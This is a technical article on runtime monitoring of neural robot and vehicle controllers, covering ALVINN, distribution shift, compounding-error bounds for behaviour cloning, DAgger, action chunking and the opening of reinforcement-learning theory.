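# Runtime monitoring of neural controllers trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning

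## How neural controllers are trained and what can change after training

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions for a machine such as a car, a robot arm or a walking robot. Engineers mostly train these networks by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, usually in simulation, and the training procedure makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. No training run covers every situation the machine will later meet. Runtime monitoring means checking the controller while it operates, so that a person or a simpler backup system can step in before it does damage.

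Most of the difficulties were already present in ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a road-follower that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images (*ALVINN*). That network drove the van at 3.5 miles per hour along a 400-metre path through woods, but the simulated roads curved less than the real one, and it had trouble with a sharp bend (*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*).

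Pomerleau then switched to training the network on human driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with 960 input units for a 30-by-32-pixel image, 5 hidden units, and 30 output units that represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to reproduce the person's steering from the camera image.

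A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings used to train ALVINN never showed how to get back from the edge, and the network was bound to stray there sooner or later. Pomerleau generated the missing data with software that turned each camera frame into 14 extra images, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van stood somewhere else on the road. A simple steering model then adjusted the driver's command for each image to give a new label, the direction that would bring the displaced van back to the point the driver had been heading for. With this addition ALVINN reached 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports 55 miles per hour for a later system.

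The shifted images did not prepare the network for changes in what lay beside the road. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove the same road in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side.

Pomerleau later gave ALVINN a way to check whether its input resembled its training data. In the scheme that Pomerleau sets out in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, the network has a second set of outputs, which try to redraw the input image from the activity of the few hidden units. Those units have room only for features that were common in training, so an unfamiliar scene comes out badly. The measure of quality is the correlation between the input image $I$ and the reconstruction $R$,

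$$\rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where bars denote averages over the image and $\sigma$ the standard deviations. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and widened into a two-lane street, the reconstruction error $1-\rho$ tracked the network's steering error with a correlation of 0.92. The van drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. The system also ran several networks side by side, each trained on a different type of road, and let the one with the best reconstruction steer.

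The 0.92 figure comes from one stretch of road and one kind of change, which happened to degrade both the reconstruction and the steering. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow training. A larger network might well reconstruct an unfamiliar scene perfectly and still steer wrongly.

### States, observations and closed loops

A controller, also called a policy, is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. The state is the actual condition of the machine and its surroundings. For a van, it includes the van's position on the road, its speed and how wet the surface is. The observation is the part of the state that the sensors deliver, and it is always incomplete. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, that a camera image can show an object's shape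 but leave its mass and friction uncertain. The action is the command sent to the steering or the motors.

The controller operates in a closed loop. It receives an observation and issues an action, which changes the state and leads to the next observation. ALVINN could repeat this loop 25 times a second. A rollout is one complete run of the controller on a task. Many recent robot controllers produce a short sequence of actions at a time, carry out the first few, and then compute a new sequence from a fresh observation.

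A controller is harder to trust than, say, an image classifier because it runs in a loop, where each action affects the next observation. After steering badly, a controller makes its next observation from a worse position, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph.

### Training by copying

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning, and ALVINN is an example of it. An expert performs the task while the machine records each observation together with the expert's action. The training program shows the network a recorded observation, compares the network's proposed action with what the expert did, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. It repeats this over the whole set of recordings, usually many times. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

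$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h,g)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $h$ the recent observations, $g$ the task (such as an instruction), $a$ the expert's action and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations. Training with this formula pushes the network to assign high probability to the expert's actions, but the formula has no term for what happens after an action.

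A network can predict the actions in held-out recordings with low error and still fail at the task. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six algorithms on eight manipulation tasks, three of them on real robots, in which low error did not guarantee success. One reason is that demonstrators may do the same task differently, which can cause failures even in familiar situations. If some pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a network that outputs the average of the two grips may cause the robot to miss both. Newer controllers help by representing several possible actions instead of one average, but the robot can still switch strategies partway through the task.

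### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning needs no expert actions. The designers write a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour. For a walking robot it might combine following the commanded speed with penalties for effort and collisions. The controller acts in a simulator, badly at first, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward. After a batch of experience, the algorithm estimates which actions led to more reward than others and changes the weights to make those actions likelier. Then the updated controller goes out and collects the next batch. The goal is to maximise

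$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[G(\tau)\big],\qquad G(\tau)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1},$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the total reward of one run $\tau$, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the length of the run, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

In reinforcement learning, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}$ averages over rollouts that the controller itself produces, whereas behaviour cloning averages over the expert's recordings. Training on reward therefore exposes the controller to the results of its own mistakes, at least those the simulator can represent.

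Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards, but like imitation learning it depends on recorded data, because it learns from a fixed log of earlier experience and does not act during training. Gao and colleagues note that if a log contains no successful attempts at inserting a cup, adding more failed attempts may not reveal how to do it.

### Which machines use which method

In 2025 and 2026, the most capable robot arms learn mainly by imitation. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, attributes the most compelling results in manipulation to large-scale learning from demonstrations, and considers vision-language-action models the strongest such controllers. These large networks take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. He judges them much less reliable than humans, and sensitive to lighting, object position and even the phrasing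 of the instruction.

Legged robots more often learn by reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. In driving, networks that map images directly to steering, as ALVINN did, and more modular designs both have a long history. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists networks that perform the whole driving task and others that handle only perception or planning.

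Many controllers are now trained first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning. According to *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026), most vision-language-action models are pretrained at large scale and then trained further on demonstrations of the particular task. The resulting controllers often do much worse in situations missing from the demonstrations, and researchers have turned to reinforcement learning as a final stage. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists many such studies. Gaps in the demonstrations, the reward or the simulator can all cause such a controller to fail, so knowing only that it was trained with reinforcement learning is little help in predicting how it will fail.

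### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a controller encounters in training and in use. It has two different sources, and a lane-keeping car can illustrate both.

Suppose a car learns by behaviour cloning from a driver who never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane. On its own, the network steers slightly too far to the right, and a second later the car is 30 centimetres off centre. The network has no examples from there, so its next command is a little worse, and the car drifts further towards the edge. This is called policy-induced shift, because the controller's own errors, rather than any change in the road or the weather, carry it into states that the data lacked. The growth of these small errors is called compounding error, and its speed depends on the task and the expert. *Is Online Interaction Necessary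 for Recovery?* (2026) describes the mismatch as one between the distribution of observations in the demonstrations, $d_E(o)$, and the distribution when the learned policy is in control, $d_{\pi_\theta}(o)$. Even an excellent copy of the expert can drift, because the world is partly random and the same action in what looks like the same state can lead to different results. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this randomness as one of several sources of deviation.

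Observations can also differ from the training data before the controller has made any mistake. This is environment shift, and it can happen to a car in the centre of its lane if fog comes down or someone knocks the camera two degrees out of line. With the misaligned camera, the road ahead looks as it would if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the network corrects an error that does not exist. If the expert took over the driving, the observations would soon look like the training data again if the controller had caused the shift, but an environmental cause such as fog would remain.

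Policy-induced shift is a smaller problem when the same car is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Early in training, the car wanders across the road, leaves it, and collects poor rewards. Over many runs, it learns to steer back from 30 centimetres off centre, and from much further, so it has already encountered in training the drift that made the copying network fail. Some shift remains because the controller visits the edges of the road less often as it gets better at staying central.

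Environment shift remains, and may be worse. If the simulator had no fog, the controller has never dealt with fog. It has also never driven on real tyres or used a real camera, so some environment shift is present as soon as it drives on a real road. In a cabinet-opening experiment described by Gao and colleagues, training on an exact digital copy of the real scene gave 100% success in simulation but 25% in reality. Stronger random variation of the simulation raised the real-world success rate to 55%, and training on a range of similar but not identical cabinets raised it to 90%.

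The two shifts also reinforce each other. Fog leads to a bad steering command, which takes the car off centre, and a network trained by imitation then has to handle both the fog and an unfamiliar position. Someone who reads only the last few seconds of the log might blame the car's position and miss the fog.

The literature often uses "covariate shift" for different kinds of change, which can mislead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term for the build-up of a cloned controller's own errors, while *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses it for a change in the colour of a table. A remedy for one may not help with the other. Pomerleau's shifted images taught ALVINN to steer back from the edge of the road, but it still failed when the ditch was on the other side.

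### Unusual inputs and actual failures

An input or state is out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under the training distribution. A controller can handle such an input without failing, and it can also fail on inputs that were common in training. Many monitors nevertheless treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "dangerous".

Whether an unusual colour matters depends on what the network uses the colour for, as the table experiment in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* illustrates. A robot had to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl, and the colours of the table and the bowl changed between training and use. A statistical detector, which accumulates evidence that new images differ from earlier ones, reacted sharply even to a mild change. The network that chose where to pick was unaffected, since its target was a red block and the block was still red. An alarm would therefore have been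 pointless for the picking, but not for the task as a whole, because the cloned controller did significantly worse in the new environments.

Controllers can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. For example, a gripper may close a centimetre short of a cup in a kitchen that looks exactly like the training kitchen. Agia describes robots that stall because the controller keeps producing the same output, and others that behave erratically because it switches between incompatible plans. He argues that such failures build up from many related errors over a run, so checks on single inputs cannot fully capture them.

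In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) propose predicting violations of a safety requirement directly, such as a car hitting something, rather than detecting unusual data. They reason that distribution shift does not always lead to failure, and that needless alarms do harm because staff who tire of over-cautious medical monitors put patients in danger. They acknowledge that the safety predictor must itself keep working under distribution shift.

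### What a runtime monitor consists of

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a controller during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a response. A proper description of a monitor includes what it observes, when it trips, and what happens next.

A runtime monitor may check the input, the network's internal activity, the proposed actions or the progress of the task. Cheng and colleagues distinguish monitors that measure distance from the training data from monitors that check a written specification, such as a minimum gap to the car in front. Such a specification is often hard to write for a vision network, since nobody can fully describe the correct interpretation of every image.

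A runtime monitor usually raises an alarm when its measurement crosses a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. The alarm must also come early enough to act on, because even an accurate one is useless after a collision. Recent detectors differ mainly in what they measure and how they set the threshold.

How a system responds to an alarm gets less attention than it deserves. ALVINN slowed down or let another network steer. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. This is sensible for an arm on a bench but would be a poor choice for a robot that is balancing or holding a heavy load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that no response is safe for every machine. The survey says designers should state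 a deadline for each response and name who has the authority to resolve the alarm. It also notes that monitors themselves can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or gaps in coverage.

### Do neural controllers need one?

The claim being tested is that neural controllers trained by imitation or reinforcement learning need monitoring while they run. Agia makes the usual argument for this in the context of robot manipulation. Everyday environments are open-ended and keep changing, so a deployed controller will eventually meet something it handles badly, however large its training set. Physical failures are costly and often irreversible, so more data alone is not enough, and someone also has to plan for failures while the controller is in use.

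The premise is reasonable, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. "Eventually" could mean once a day or once a century, and the fact that failures occur does not show that a monitor would predict them.

Further training has produced large improvements in reliability. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretrained policies are not reliable enough for real use, and uses reinforcement learning on real robots to fine-tune vision-language-action models. It reports 30 successes in 30 trials across all the tasks evaluated, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. Gao and colleagues cite a similar system, HIL-SERL, which used human corrections to help raise mean success from 49.7% for an imitation baseline to 100%. However, these samples are small. Thirty successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, and the trials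 provide little evidence about conditions that were not tested.

A controller that has been tested or verified before deployment may still need a runtime monitor, because a proof holds only under its assumptions and a test covers only the configuration tested. Fog or a crooked camera can violate those assumptions or change that configuration, and a monitor can check for this during operation. It would add only overhead and false alarms if engineers could establish before deployment that the controller behaves acceptably everywhere it will operate. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes runtime monitoring as accepting weaker guarantees in return for a method that copes with larger systems. On that view, monitoring is a fallback for when a proof is out of reach.

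So the disagreement depends largely on measurable quantities: how often controllers still fail after the best available training and testing, how many of those failures a monitor catches while there is time to act, whether the response leads to a better outcome than doing nothing, and how many runs that would have succeeded are spoiled by false alarms.

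## Theory of imitation learning: how small errors compound

A car trained by behaviour cloning can drift out of its lane even in good weather, on the same road where the driver recorded the demonstrations. How far it drifts depends on how often the network errs, how many decisions a run contains, and whether the car can recover from an error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived a bound in which the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length.

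### The quadratic bound

Let a task take $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 0 could mean that the car is in its lane and 1 that it is off the road. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a run under controller $\pi$, with $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learned controller. Suppose that the learned controller picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. An engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the network on held-out demonstrations. The theorem is then

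$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

To derive it, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a disagreement at step $t$, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. As long as the controller has made every choice as the expert would, it is in a state that the expert could have reached, and $\varepsilon_t$ still describes its chance of going wrong. The probability that it goes wrong for the first time at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. The demonstrations give no information about what it does after that, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one:

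$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the controller can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake can lead to further errors.

Take $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, which at ALVINN's 25 decisions a second is 40 seconds of driving. If every error costs 1 for a single step and the car is then back where the expert would have been, the expected extra cost is $T\varepsilon=0.1$. Now suppose that the first error loses the expert's path for good, and every step from then on costs 1. The chance of having erred by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected cost is

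$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left[1-(1-0.0001)^t\right]\approx 48 .$$

Hardly any single run costs 48. About 90.5% of runs finish without an error, and the other 9.5% cost roughly 509 each.

The bound of $T^2\varepsilon=100$ is about twice as high because it also covers errors concentrated at the start. If the controller errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never afterwards, its average error rate over 1,000 steps is still 0.0001. But each failed run now has the full cost of 1,000, so the expected cost is exactly 100. The bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions.

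| Steps | Errors stay isolated | First error is permanent | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,679 | 10,000 |

In the last row the bound equals the highest cost possible, so it carries no information.

An error can be permanent without causing a crash. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of lecture notes, describes a game with two buttons in which the correct button depends on a picture and on the previous press. A player who presses the wrong button once and then follows the rule perfectly is wrong at every later step until a second mistake cancels the first. The expert never erred, so the demonstrations do not show how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula by Kääriäinen for a similar prediction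 problem, which gives about 47 expected mistakes with the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$.

For the same network accuracy, the bound is 1,000 times the figure for isolated errors. One can therefore infer very little about a long run from accuracy on held-out demonstrations without also knowing how well the machine recovers.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues measure how hard it is to recover from a mistake with a number $u$. It is the most that one wrong action, in any state the controller reaches, can add to the total cost of a run when the expert takes over for the remaining steps, compared with the expert choosing that action too. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the lane within five steps, $u$ is at most about 5. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$.

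They then prove that

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the rate of disagreement on the states that the learned controller itself visits. For the proof, imagine that the controller drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement there. It takes $T$ such moves to get from a run driven wholly by the expert to one driven wholly by the controller. With $u=5$ and $\varepsilon'=0.0001$, 1,000 steps cost at most 0.5 extra.

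$\varepsilon'$ cannot be measured on the demonstrations, because the states it covers depend on the controller, which is still in training. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects data from those states in rounds.

1. The expert performs the task, and the training program fits a first controller to the recordings.
2. This controller runs the task while the system records the states it reaches. In some versions the expert makes a share of the decisions, and the share shrinks from round to round.
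3. The expert states, for each recorded state, which action it would have taken there.
4. The training program adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and fits a new controller to the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers finally keep the controller that does best in validation.

If the car drifts 30 centimetres off centre in one round, the next controller trains on the right command for that position. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but he chose the displacements in advance and used a steering model instead of an expert to supply the commands.

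The proof that this works borrows from online learning, the theory of making a series of predictions and adjusting after each. In every round, the current controller incurs an error on the states that it visits itself. Refitting to all past data is a strategy called follow-the-leader, and for suitable loss functions it has "no regret": its average loss over many rounds approaches, or falls below, that of the best single controller chosen in hindsight. Call the loss of that best controller $\varepsilon_N$, where $N$ is the number of rounds. If the average over the rounds is close to $\varepsilon_N$, at least one of the controllers must do about that well on its own states. Its cost is then at most

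$$J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$. For a fixed $u$ the cost now grows in proportion to the length of the run, instead of its square.

Several conditions have to hold. The task must allow recovery from mistakes, since the quadratic growth returns when $u$ is close to $T$. A single controller must be able to imitate the expert on all the states collected, or $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds there are. This can be impossible if the expert sees things that the network's sensors don't detect. The loss function must also be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with one lowest point), or the learning method must have no regret for some other reason. The linear controllers that Ross and colleagues tested meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't, so for them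 the theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to help but no guarantee.

The main demonstration of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps are all similar and contain no recoveries. The DAgger controller almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its recordings never showed Mario right up against an obstacle. DAgger's controllers reached this position in later rounds and learned to get out of it. Even the best controller, though, travelled only about 3,030 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

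Fifteen laps of labelling is far less than the theory requires. With a few runs per round, the basic guarantee requires on the order of $T^2$ rounds, or a million for a task of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. But a game is also an easy setting for the method. Someone has to label every new batch of states, and a person may find it hard to give good steering commands to a car that does not respond to them. The early controllers also have to make their mistakes before anyone can label them, which would be unacceptable on a public road without a safety driver.

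### When the penalty for length disappears

Later work suggests that plain cloning may not need this help when the actions are discrete, such as pressing one of four buttons. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that with log-loss, the length of the task may do no harm at all. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses this result. Log-loss, the quantity in the behaviour-cloning formula of the previous section, is very large when the network gives the expert's action a probability near zero.

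The reason is easiest to see when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a run departs from the expert's choices at any step, and let $R$ be the maximum cost of a run. The extra cost is then at most $\delta R$. Substituting $\delta\le T\varepsilon$ and $R=T$ gives the quadratic bound. But log-loss summed over whole demonstrations controls $\delta$ directly. If the same network acts at every step, longer demonstrations also supply more training examples, so for a given number of demonstrations $\delta$ need not grow with their length. If $R$ is also fixed, for example because each run is scored only as a success or a failure, the bound on the extra cost does not grow with length.

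This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as $T$ grows. Here, the longer recordings reduce $\varepsilon$. The quadratic bound remains correct, but it poorly predicts the effect of more data on a controller with discrete actions.

### Continuous actions

The argument fails at its first step for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques, because any difference from the expert counts as a disagreement, even an output of 3.001 degrees where the expert chose 3. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the average error of a learned function shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, while the probability of an exact mismatch stays at 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the quadratic bound and any bound on $\delta$ are useless. The important question for a continuous controller is how the machine responds to small errors.

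They therefore look at machines that respond as well as one could wish. A system is exponentially stable, in their sense, if the effect of any disturbance dies away by a constant factor per step. For two runs with states $x$ and $x'$ and commands $u$ and $u'$ (here $u$ is a command, no longer the measure of recovery), the definition requires

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

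The first term is the remaining effect of a different starting point, and the sum is the remaining effect of different commands, with older commands counting for less. In their main theorem, this holds both for the machine without feedback control (open-loop stability) and for the machine under the expert's control.

Even so, cloning can fail badly. The theorem constructs a family of tasks on which a learner can imitate the expert to within a small error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's own states, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. But for any method that produces a "simple" controller, at least one task in the family makes the extra cost in use at least

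$$C_2\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

with $C_2$ a constant and $L$ and $M$ limits on how steep and how sharply curved the controller may be. A simple controller is a smooth function of the current state alone, with no randomness except noise of the same kind everywhere. A standard network trained to minimise squared error is close to this description. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches roughly 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, until the cap on the right takes over. If the error on the expert's states halves whenever the number of demonstrations doubles, every 14 extra steps call for twice as many demonstrations. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink with $T$, so the average is not the product of a few freak runs.

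The theorem applies to every method of learning from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner cannot try out actions and the resulting controller is simple.

### Two machines that look the same

The proof uses two machines that no learner can distinguish using the demonstrations. In a toy version, the state is a single number, the deviation $x$ from the intended path, which halves at every step without a command. On machine A, a command $u$ adds to the deviation, so the next value is $0.5x+u$. On machine B, the motor is wired in reverse, so the next value is $0.5x-u$. The expert on A gives the command $u=-x$, and the expert on B gives $u=x$. In both cases the deviation becomes $-0.5x$ and shrinks towards zero over repeated steps. But if A's controller runs on machine B, the deviation becomes $1.5x$ at each step, so one millimetre grows to more than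 three metres in 20 steps.

Recordings in which $x$ stays at zero are identical for both machines, so a learner cannot tell from them which machine it has. In the toy version, it could safely give no command. The construction by Simchowitz and colleagues has more dimensions, and giving no command there would fit the demonstrations badly. A learner that imitates well must therefore respond in some way, and any simple response destabilises at least one of the two machines. Smoothness matters because a smooth controller cannot copy the expert on the path and then abruptly switch to giving no command just off it.

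The argument assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, meaning how the machine responds to commands. A learner that knew them could consider only controllers that stabilise the machine. The loss in performance would then be at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the run, although finding such a controller may take a great deal of computing. The lower bound therefore matters less to the many engineers who have a usable model of their machine. It is most relevant where contact, friction or soft materials make the response hard to model.

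Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system deliberately built to be hard in this way. The expert never moves in one direction, and they measured how far each learned controller strayed in that direction. A plain network trained on squared error strayed further and further. Random commands, and no commands at all, gave larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned controller, because the system's own stability kept the errors from accumulating. Sending no commands would not complete a real task, but the comparison shows that feedback from the learned network caused the growth, since the system was stable without it.

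### Remedies, and what they need from the machine

Many robot controllers already use action chunking, which means carrying out a short sequence of commands between observations. In the same simulation, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially if the machine is open-loop stable.

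For example, suppose a learner mistakes toy machine B for toy machine A, observes a deviation $x$, and plans the four commands that A's expert would give, $-x$, $0.5x$, $-0.25x$ and $0.125x$. If it executes them on machine B without observing the deviation again, the deviation becomes $1.5x$, $0.25x$, $0.375x$ and finally about $0.06x$. If it instead made the same mistake but observed the deviation before each command, the deviation would grow to about $5x$ after four commands. The planned commands are wrong, but they shrink at each step, which lets the machine's own damping reduce the deviation.

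Executing a chunk of actions without new observations is risky on a machine that is not stable by itself. A robot balancing on two legs starts to fall during the chunk, and no correction comes until the next observation. A car is also unstable in this sense, because if it points one degree off line, it keeps moving away from the lane. Robot arms are often stable. Zhang and colleagues point out that many learned controllers for arms output a desired position, which a fast conventional controller then tracks, and that this inner loop makes the combined system stable. The guarantee therefore covers a good part of current manipulation work, although a longer chunk also means a slower reaction if someone moves an object.

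Diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in several passes, are another partial remedy. Engineers usually choose them to copy demonstrators who do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues found that these policies' errors also compounded less in the simulation, where the expert had only one way of acting. Their randomness can vary from state to state, so they fall outside the class of simple controllers in the main theorem. But another theorem in the paper covers a broad class of smooth random controllers that act on the current state. On some stable tasks, the error of these controllers still either grows exponentially over time or falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrations does.

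Both remedies change the controller but not the recordings it learns from. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine may be unstable and the algorithm learns only from the expert's ordinary runs, errors grow exponentially in the worst case, whatever the algorithm or type of controller. Those runs don't contain the information needed to prevent this growth.

Plain behaviour cloning can keep compounding errors within limits, even on a machine that is unstable without control, if the expert stabilises the machine and the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang and colleagues obtain such data by adding random noise to the expert's commands during recording. The noise knocks the machine slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. On the toy machines, a single nudge would be enough to show which way the motor is wired.

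This weakens the case for DAgger. Zhang and colleagues prove that querying the expert repeatedly is unnecessary for these tasks, because fixed-size noise added from the start covers the directions in which errors would grow. In simulations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning with enough noise matched methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than plain noise because poor early controllers led it to collect unhelpful states. However, the expert must be able to cope with the disturbances, and few human drivers would accept random changes to their steering at motorway speed.

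### A network that shifts the states it meets

The theorems so far compare a learned controller with the expert it replaces. Engineers also add networks to a conventional controller that stays in place. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses what happens when such a network is trained offline and then runs in the control loop with its weights frozen.

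Near the intended motion, Lippi approximates the shift in the state as

$$\Delta x\approx(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde\theta .$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the error in the network's weights, $\Lambda$ describes how the weights affect the next state through the command, and $\Phi$ describes how much of a deviation carries over from one step to the next. With a single state variable and $\Phi=0.9$, a constant error in the command eventually moves the machine ten times as far as it does in one step. Any weight error that changes the command therefore moves the machine away from the states it would ideally visit. The result is local, and the shift it predicts is bounded as long as the conventional controller keeps the loop stable.

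Lippi tested the idea on a simulated oscillator, a rough model of an exoskeleton joint that gets stiffer as it bends. A small network with eight hidden units learned from 150 samples of gentle motion and then had to help with much larger motion. With the network frozen, the motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, against 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, so anyone who looked only at the stable runs would have approved the network. A version that kept learning during operation, with a limit on the size of each update, reached an error of 0.004.

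The 64% is weak evidence for policy-induced shift. Lippi enlarged the motion and put the network in the loop at the same time, and the stiffness that caused the trouble barely showed in the gentle calibration data. At least part of the shift therefore came from the new task. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that kept the reference motion the same. The result also comes from a single simulated joint.

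### From worst cases to actual robots

The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Simchowitz and colleagues assume that nothing outside the controller has changed since the demonstrations. The controller can therefore fail even with the same road, camera and load. A check for fog or a crooked camera would miss such failures, at least at the start, when every observation looks normal.

A lower bound proves that at least one bad task exists within a family of tasks designed for the proof, but it doesn't establish how often errors compound on real robots. Predicting the failure rate of a particular arm or car requires knowing its error rate on the states it visits, how well it recovers, and whether the learned controller stabilises it.

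The theorems help show when a monitor could be useful, although none of them includes one. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, it takes about 142 steps to go from a millimetre to a metre. At 25 decisions a second, that is nearly six seconds, perhaps enough for an alarm and a response. The DAgger analysis measures recovery by the extra cost that remains when the expert takes over immediately after a wrong action. If this cost is small, a prompt handover can prevent most of the damage. If it is close to $T$, even a perfect backup would come too late, and the monitor would have to trip before the error.

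## Theory of reinforcement learning: what training on reward leaves uncovered

Reinforcement learning lets a controller practise in the states that its own actions lead to, so the drift that undermines behaviour cloning becomes part of the training. Training usually covers more than one environment, such as a range of simulated roads, and the objective is the expected discounted reward over all of them:

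$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,M)}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $M$ is a training environment, $\mu$ is the distribution from which the training program draws it, and $\tau$ is a run of the controller $\pi$ in $M$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward of a run is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, and a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

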